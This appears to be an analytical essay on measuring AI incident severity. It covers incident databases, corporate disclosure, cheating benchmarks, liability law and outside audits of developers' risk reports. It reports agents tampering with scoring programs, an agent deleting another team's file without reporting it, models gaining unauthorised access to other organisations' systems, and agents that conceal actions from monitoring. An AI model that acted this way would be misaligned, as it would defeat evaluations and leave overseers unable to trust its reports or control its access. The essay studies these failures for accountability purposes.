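An auditor could plant harmless test incidents in the logs and count how many the company's monitoring catches. The auditor could also search the logs in two different ways. If one search finds 60 incidents, the other finds 50, and 30 are in both, then the second search caught half of what the first one found. It probably caught about half of all the incidents, so the total would be about 100. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, and an agent that conceals what it did could easily evade both.

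Companies seldom volunteer much about incidents that are already public. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have marked reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found such an acknowledgement for only 5.8% of the incidents added since then. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which built a taxonomy from 202 privacy and ethical incidents, also reports that developers and users of AI disclose too little.

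### What incident databases can support

The AI Incident Database's editors advise readers to treat it as a record of "public incidents", because an incident generally has to be notable enough for the press to cover. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told Time that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny, that journalists cover only some incidents, and that not all of those reach the database. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives a similar warning about the monitor's collection, which also comes from news articles.

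These databases are good evidence that a type of harm has happened and can happen again. Developers can use them to decide what to test for, and researchers can use them to compare similar cases. Richards and colleagues, for instance, studied which incidents led companies to respond. The databases are much weaker evidence about which developer is safest, because they lack the exposure figures needed to turn counts into rates. An analysis of AI journalism by the AI Incident Database also lists missing cost information as a limitation of its data.

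MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has a view that shows which developers are associated with the most incidents, and with which severities of harm. It is a reasonable place to look for cases, but using it to rank developers would mostly penalise large and famous companies. Language models produce the severity ratings, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that such ratings can cluster together, which could hide real differences between developers.

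Reports from users depend less on journalists. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from the code-sharing site GitHub and two discussion forums. A language model rated 41% of them as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3% as severe. "Negligible" means no real damage, so a reckless action that happened to break nothing gets the lowest rating. People who post on these sites are often programmers, so a developer whose agents write code will probably attract more reports than one whose agents book holidays.

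### What companies tell investors

Listed companies must disclose material events to investors, so their filings could in principle provide a good check on the news. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested this with 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database that they could match to 21 US-listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

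Companies identified only 4 of the 307 incidents in their filings. For another 3, the company reported a related lawsuit or investigation but didn't describe the incident in enough detail to identify it. For 278, the filings contained only general language about that kind of technology or harm, and less than a third of this language matched both the technology and the harm. The filings contained nothing related to the remaining 22. When Chincholikar and Chawla later rechecked the borderline cases, one of the 3 moved up to identified, which would bring the total to 5.

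A ranking based on these filings would mislead investors by suggesting that General Motors had the worst record and Alphabet had no incidents. General Motors had only 14 of the 307 incidents, but it accounts for 3 of the 7 with any specific disclosure. Alphabet had 86, and the filings identified none of them.

The amounts of money that companies disclose are also a poor measure of harm. Zillow reported a charge of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its driverless car company. Those are costs to the companies, which may be far larger or smaller than the harm to anyone else. Companies made no specific disclosure about the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, perhaps because most of the harm fell on other people.

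None of this means the companies broke the law. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that many incidents may not have been material to investors, and that the United States had no general duty to report AI incidents during the period. They also couldn't tell whether companies disclose severe incidents more often, because the filings contained some specific disclosure for only 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 mildest ones.

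The original 307 incidents are not a fair sample for ranking developers either. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of them, and the study excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when the researchers copied the database in July 2026.

### Giving every model the same tasks

Giving every model the same test avoids many of these problems. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched a public tracker of its results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The tracker lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according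 to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

Every model attempts the same scenarios, so none looks bad merely because its customers give it harder work or use it more. The results also don't depend on how candid each developer is, since Gray Swan itself looks for the cheating and publishes what it finds. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

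The tester still has to recognise cheating when it happens. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that testers usually rely on people or language models to inspect the agent's work, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes detection the same for every model, but it covers only the loopholes the designer put there.

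A cheating rate is closer to regret than to realised harm, because it measures what the agent did and a test usually has no victim. But it doesn't measure severity, because every run with cheating counts the same. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. That run counts the same as one in which an agent takes a shortcut that would harm nobody.

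To turn cheating rates into regret per session, a scorer needs two more numbers for each kind of task:

regret per session = Σⱼ fⱼ cⱼ rⱼ

Here fⱼ is the share of real sessions that involve task kind j, cⱼ is the model's cheating rate on that kind, and rⱼ is the average regret when the model cheats on it. The formula leaves out regret from honest mistakes, which a cheating test doesn't measure.

Suppose there are only two kinds of task and two models, P and Q:

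| | Formatting reports | Clearing shared storage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real sessions | 95% | 5% |
| Average regret of a cheat | $1 | $2,000 |
| P's cheating rate | 40% | 0% |
| Q's cheating rate | 0% | 4% |

Averaged over the two tasks, P cheats 20% of the time and Q cheats 2% of the time. But P's regret is 0.95 × 0.40 × $1 = $0.38 per session, while Q's is more than ten times as large, at 0.05 × 0.04 × $2,000 = $4.00.

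Small cheats still arguably deserve attention as a warning. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such a model may behave worse when more is at stake. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That is a good reason to investigate a model with a score of 62.8%, but it doesn't show how much worse that model is than one with a score of 20%.

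Each score is also for a single model, and a developer usually has several. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Google's customers used only these two models, the company's average would be 35.4% with equal use of both, but 13.5% if Neon accounted for 90% of use. Comparing developers therefore requires exposure figures, even when testing their models doesn't.

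Small gaps between scores are weak evidence of a real difference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be several times that of another model with nearly the same score, or it could be lower. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

The choice of test can also change the order. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Longer tasks might change the order again, because an agent that rarely cheats in a short exercise may have many more opportunities to cheat in a job that takes all day. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with tempting shortcuts, and links some of the tasks into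 chains to imitate longer work.

### Whose decision counts

Outside a test, a developer shares control over its model with the deployer and the user. In a recent case in the AI Incident Database, an AI medical scribe, which writes up doctors' appointments, added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to the record of an Australian patient, Rebecca Green. The developer could perhaps have made the scribe flag statements that nobody had made during the appointment. The clinic could have required checks, and the doctor could have read the notes before relying on them. Green had agreed to let the AI transcribe the appointment, but given what she knew, that decision carried almost no regret.

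A harm total offers no natural way to divide the harm in such a case, just as it offered none for the shop's deleted records. The AI Incident Database has fields for developers and deployers but no separate field for a user who misuses a system, and Richards and colleagues found a case that listed an unknown hacker as the deployer.

People also disagree about which company an incident belongs to. Chincholikar and Chawla assigned each incident to a single company, and in 27 cases they had at least two listed companies to choose from. A second researcher, who couldn't see their choices, picked a different company in 14 of the 27, so small differences between developers' totals mean little. The problem arose less often than it might have because one company had both developed and deployed the system in 222 of the 307 incidents.

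Regret scores each party separately on the decisions it could have made differently. The scores can add up to more than the loss the parties could have prevented. Suppose a medical scribe's errors have an expected loss of $16 per hundred appointments if nobody takes any care. A filter by the developer would halve the loss, as would spot checks by the clinic. If the doctor read every note, the loss would fall by three quarters. Together, the three safeguards would reduce it to $1. For simplicity, suppose they cost nothing.

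With no safeguards in place, the developer could have saved $8, the clinic $8 and the doctor $12. These regrets add up to $28, although only $15 of the loss was avoidable, because each party's regret includes savings that the others could also have made.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, removes the overlap. The scorer imagines the parties adding their safeguards one after another, notes how much each safeguard reduces the loss, and averages each safeguard's reductions over all six orders. The doctor's reading saves $12 if it comes first, $6 if it comes after one other safeguard and $3 if it comes last, for an average of $7.

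| | Regret if the others take no care | Share of the avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $8 | $4 |
| Clinic | $8 | $4 |
| Doctor | $12 | $7 |
| Total | $28 | $15 |

The shares add up correctly, so they suit a table that covers developers, deployers and users together. A company that both built the scribe and ran the clinic would get $8. But the method does not account for who had a duty to act or who knew about the errors. It gives the doctor the largest share because reading the notes works best, even if the developer had promised that nobody needed to. A scorer can allow for this by treating the promise as a separate decision by the developer, with its own regret.

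The separate regrets in the first column are more useful for judging a single party, because each is based on what that party should have done, given how it could expect the others to behave. But the scorer can't add these regrets together.

A developer's regret score depends on how careful its customers are. The missing filter has a regret of $8 if the clinic and the doctor take no care, but only $2 if the doctor reads every note. Two developers that sell identical scribes could get very different scores because one sells to careful doctors. When comparing developers, the scorer should assume the same typical deployers and users for all of them. When reviewing a single incident, it is fairer to use what the developer knew about its actual customers.

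Users sometimes do harm on purpose. The AI Incident Database lists two cases, in California and Kansas, in which police officers used Flock Safety's licence-plate readers to track women they were involved with. Most people would blame the officers first, and their decisions have by far the largest regret if the scorer counts the harm to the women. But the police departments could have checked their officers' searches, and the developer could have required a case number for each search, if it didn't already.

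The regret for those omissions depends on how likely the misuse looked at the time. Before any such case was known, the developer might reasonably have thought the risk was small. After the Kansas arrest became public in 2022, any department that still let its officers search without checks was taking a known risk. An officer's crime doesn't cancel that regret, but the developer's score shouldn't include the officer's.

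The same approach applies to an evaluation that goes wrong, such as the one involving Trajectory Labs in which agents probed Epoch AI's website. The model's developer gets a score for how the model could be expected to behave when used by a typical evaluator, and the evaluation firm gets one for its decisions about the test. If the firm knew that the model tended to stray from its task and gave it an open internet connection anyway, the firm's regret could be larger than the developer's.

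## What each measure rewards developers for doing

When customers or regulators act on severity scores, developers have a reason to improve theirs. Both measures give developers some reward for making their agents safer and some for influencing what the scorer finds out.

### A developer judged by harm

A developer that wants a lower harm total can prevent damage, contain it quickly or take on less risky work. Suppose an agent leaks a customer's passwords. If staff notice within the hour and cancel the passwords, the harm may be limited to an afternoon's work, but if they take a week, someone could steal a database. Any precaution that works lowers the total, even if the scorer doesn't know how staff noticed the leak or doesn't agree that watching for leaks was a sensible use of their time.

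A developer can also lower its total of realised harm by turning work down, even when the work is worth doing. Developer C, whose agent recovers files from failing disks, could cut its total to zero by refusing every disk. Many owners would then lose their files anyway, but those losses would not count against C.

A harm total also rewards a developer for not looking for past incidents, because a search can raise the total but can't lower it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that the company came across in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched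 about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

A developer can also blame something else for the harm. The four incidents happened in a partner's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later walked back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic instead names a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The misconfiguration and the models' faults could both be causes, but a scorer who accepted only the first explanation would probably count most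 of the harm against the partner.

### A developer judged by regret

Regret rewards good decisions whether or not they change the outcome. Suppose the company with a one in twenty chance each year of a $100 million disaster could remove the risk with a safeguard costing $2 million a year. In nineteen years out of twenty, buying the safeguard wouldn't change the harm total. But it would lower regret by $3 million every year, which is the $5 million of expected harm minus the cost. This difference matters to a manager who plans to leave in three years, because there is an 86% chance that no disaster would happen in that time even without the safeguard.

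A developer can also lower its regret by persuading the scorer to change a probability estimate. In the workbook case, leaving the shared folder out of the records cuts the regret of the upload from $3,700 to $1,500. Suppose the developer then persuades the scorer to lower the estimated chance that a stranger would copy the file from 3% to 1%. The expected loss of the upload is now $2,000, including the $1,000 for disobedience, while asking the user, the only recorded alternative, costs $2,500. The upload becomes the best available action, so its regret is zero. The developer may have done all this without lying, since 1% was within the range the reviewers thought possible.

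Scoring by regret can discourage safety research. A developer that invents a better safeguard makes a better action available, so its agents score higher regret whenever they act without it. A developer that cared only about its score would avoid looking for safeguards it might not want to pay for.

### Negligence and strict liability

Accident law offers a similar choice between negligence, where people pay for an accident only if they failed to take a reasonable precaution, and strict liability, where they pay even if they were careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many jurisdictions is liable if the animal hurts anyone.

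A well-known test for negligence is the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947 in a case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden (cost) of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the resulting loss. This version assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk.

In the database example, a backup costs $1,000. Skipping it has an expected loss of $2,000, even if the agent stops at any warning, so skipping it is negligent. The regret is the expected loss minus the cost of the backup (P × L − B), or $1,000. A court applying the Hand formula only has to decide whether there was any regret, while a scorer has to work out how large it was.

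Courts use something close to regret to decide whether a company was negligent. Once they find negligence, though, the company pays only for the harm that followed, so it owes nothing if the database survives.

### Doubling a deployment

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two rules lead people to do different amounts of a risky activity. Under negligence, drivers who take due care never pay for hitting a pedestrian, so they have a reason to drive carefully but no reason to drive less, even though every extra mile adds some risk. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident, so they consider both how carefully to drive and whether the trip is worth taking.

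The same applies to a developer deciding how widely to deploy an agent. Suppose each session causes outsiders an expected $0.50 of harm, and a filter costing $0.10 per session cuts that to $0.20. The filter easily passes the Hand test, so the developer installs it. After paying for the filter, the developer gains $1 from each of the first million sessions a year, but would gain only $0.15 from each of the second million, because the most valuable uses come first.

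| | 1 million sessions | 2 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the developer | $1,000,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Harm to outsiders | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Benefit minus harm | $800,000 | $750,000 |
| Harm per session | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Regret within sessions | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, the developer pays for none of the harm, so it doubles the deployment and gains $150,000. Under strict liability, doubling would add $200,000 to what it pays for harm, so it stays at a million sessions.

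If the scorer looks only at decisions within sessions, regret works like negligence here and gives the developer no reason to limit the expansion. The scorer can correct this by treating the expansion as a decision with a regret of $50,000. But that requires knowing what the extra sessions were worth, and the developer is the main source of that figure.

If the number of sessions doubles and harm per session stays the same, total harm doubles, as would the payments of a strictly liable developer. Dividing total harm by the number of sessions makes the comparison between developers fairer, but it also removes the reward for limiting a risky deployment.

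Shavell assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and, for most of the argument, that courts can tell who took due care. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI agents. Mistakes about due care are a particular problem for a negligence rule, because the rule depends on courts judging due care correctly.

### A score is not a payment

Strict liability lets a company weigh harm against revenue, because both are measured in money. If the second million sessions were worth $0.30 each, a strictly liable developer would run them, pay the extra $200,000 and still be $100,000 better off. If the harm total were only published, the extra sessions would make it look worse, and nobody knows in advance what that would cost the developer. It might lose nothing, or a contract worth millions. A developer may also care more about not coming last in a ranking than about the amount of harm behind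 its score.

A published score also doesn't directly protect outsiders. Shavell describes restaurants whose customers know the average risk of food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. If restaurants aren't liable, a clean one can't charge more, so none has a reason to spend money on hygiene. Scores for individual restaurants would help, and scores for individual developers could help their customers in the same way. But Hugging Face wasn't choosing an agent when OpenAI's models broke in. A score protects organisations in that position only if customers or regulators care about harm to others, and it doesn't compensate them.

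A scorer can count a $10,000 loss in full against both the developer and the deployer, as long as nobody adds the two scores together. Liability payments are less flexible. Shavell proves that when both the injurer and the victim can reduce the risk, no liability rule based on care and harm gets both to choose the right amount of care and activity. Each would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible because the victim receives whatever the injurer pays.

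### The 2026 debate about strict liability for AI

Much of the case for strict liability in 2026 is about incentives. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable, so that they make their models safe before release rather than after a disaster. The bill would also void contracts that pass the cost to someone else, bar forced arbitration, and give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that the rule would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking to profit.

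Strict liability also avoids the need for an official list of precautions. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this argument in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview that predates the 2026 incidents. He thinks that even the leading companies don't know how to build safe systems, and that the law should therefore let them work it out and make them pay for the harm if they fail.

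Some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for, and a disaster that ends the legal system would leave nobody to sue. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages to smaller cases that could have gone much worse. For example, a system with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people has an expected loss of 100 deaths. At $10 million a life, the figure the interviewer gives for US regulators, that is $1 billion, which courts would spread over the smaller cases. A company would then pay only if harm occurred, but the amount would depend partly on the risk it took. This would require changing US law, which currently allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and limits their size.

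Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying strict liability to all AI harms, but acknowledges that it is hard to say when a self-driving car is negligent or to prove that a neural network is defective.

The most important objection for severity scores comes from Ramakrishnan (2026), who calls liability after the event inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. A company that investigates a danger may be producing evidence for a future plaintiff. Scoring incidents by total realised harm also rewards developers for not looking for risks, and liability adds a financial reason not to look. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or neutral outside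 experts need powers to ensure that developers investigate properly.

It is also unclear how much the law will change. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), law professor Ryan Calo says US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has brought several suits against AI providers, argues there that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can provide much of the liability needed. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) considers the restriction to uncommon activities a mistake in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. If courts apply this restriction to AI agents, the case for strict liability will weaken as agents spread, even though negligence liability does nothing to limit that spread.

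Legislators are considering changes short of full strict liability. The CLAIM Act, a proposal by Representative Lori Trahan, would make lawsuits against AI developers easier for third parties to bring, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In Europe, the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive left gaps that the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

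### Outside scoring and METR's reviews

The most direct remedy for gaming is to have someone other than the developer do the scoring. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are a useful example. They assess a company's estimates of risk rather than particular incidents, but a regret score depends on similar estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

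*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes itself as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A heading in Mowshowitz's article summarises the result as METR questioning the method but agreeing that the risk was low. Reviewers who rely entirely on a company's own report can find weak arguments in it, but not incidents that the company left out.

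Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and extensive unpublished data for a second review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains what the extra access revealed. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible but more reassuring than the private wording. A developer could describe the expected loss from an incident in the same way.

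However, the public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the second review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe some of what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of the rest.

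Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they shouldn't. METR has about 35 employees, some with close friends at AI companies. It takes no cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Still, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the report's evidence didn't establish its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. This criticism is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't answer the points about staffing and access. If a developer can withdraw a scorer's access over a bad score, the scorer needs a legal right to the records.

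An outside scorer who assesses several developers also needs similar access to each. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that this is possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot. If only one company opened its files, the scorer would know most about that company.

### Lists, logs and early reports

A fixed list of alternatives makes it harder for a developer to claim that it had no better option. For deletions, the list might include making a backup and asking the user. The scorer would compare every deletion with the best action on the list, unless the developer could show that none of the listed actions was possible. But developers may do only what is on the list. Someone also has to update the list as agents gain new abilities, and developers will lobby over each addition.

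Requiring developers to keep logs solves the problem of thin records, provided that missing logs count against the developer. In the workbook case, the regret was between $1,450 and $19,000. If the scorer uses the top of the range whenever a required log is missing, the developer gains nothing by deleting it. A developer that loses its logs by accident would also get the higher score, which is harsh but gives it a reason to keep copies.

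Logs can contain customers' files and passwords, so keeping them longer creates its own risk of harm. But Anthropic found its January incident in August, so deleting the logs after six months would have erased the evidence.

Protection for early reporters has to outweigh the benefit of keeping quiet. Suppose an incident would score 10, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it if the developer says nothing. Hiding it then gives the developer an expected score of 2. A developer that cares only about its score will report the incident only if reporting reduces the score by more than 80%. Reductions that large would make the published record almost useless. The scorer could instead multiply the score of any concealed incident by more than five. But the scorer would then need proof that the developer knew about the incident, because otherwise the penalty would also fall on companies that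 search their logs late and report what they find.

Reducing fines for companies that report early may be better than changing the score. This would be similar to the safe harbours that GovAI suggested. The record then stays complete, but some careless companies escape punishment. If the protection also covered lawsuits, victims would lose compensation.

### Publishing both scores

Publishing realised harm beside regret makes some kinds of gaming easier to spot, because they affect only one of the scores:

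| What the developer does | Effect on the harm total | Effect on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes causation | Lower | Little change |
| Claims it had no better option | No change | Lower |
| Argues for low probabilities | No change | Lower |
| Keeps thin logs | Lower if causation becomes harder to prove | Lower, unless missing logs count against it |
| Avoids looking for incidents | Lower | Lower |

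A developer that reports very little regret but causes serious harm year after year has probably underestimated its risks, had very bad luck or taken on unusually dangerous work. Any of these is a good reason to examine its estimates.

Producing two scores takes more work than producing one, and the two will often differ on which developer is safest. Each developer can then advertise the score that makes it look better, as A, B and C could. Publishing both also does little about the problem in the last row of the table, so an auditor would still have to test how well each developer looks for incidents, for example by planting some in its logs.
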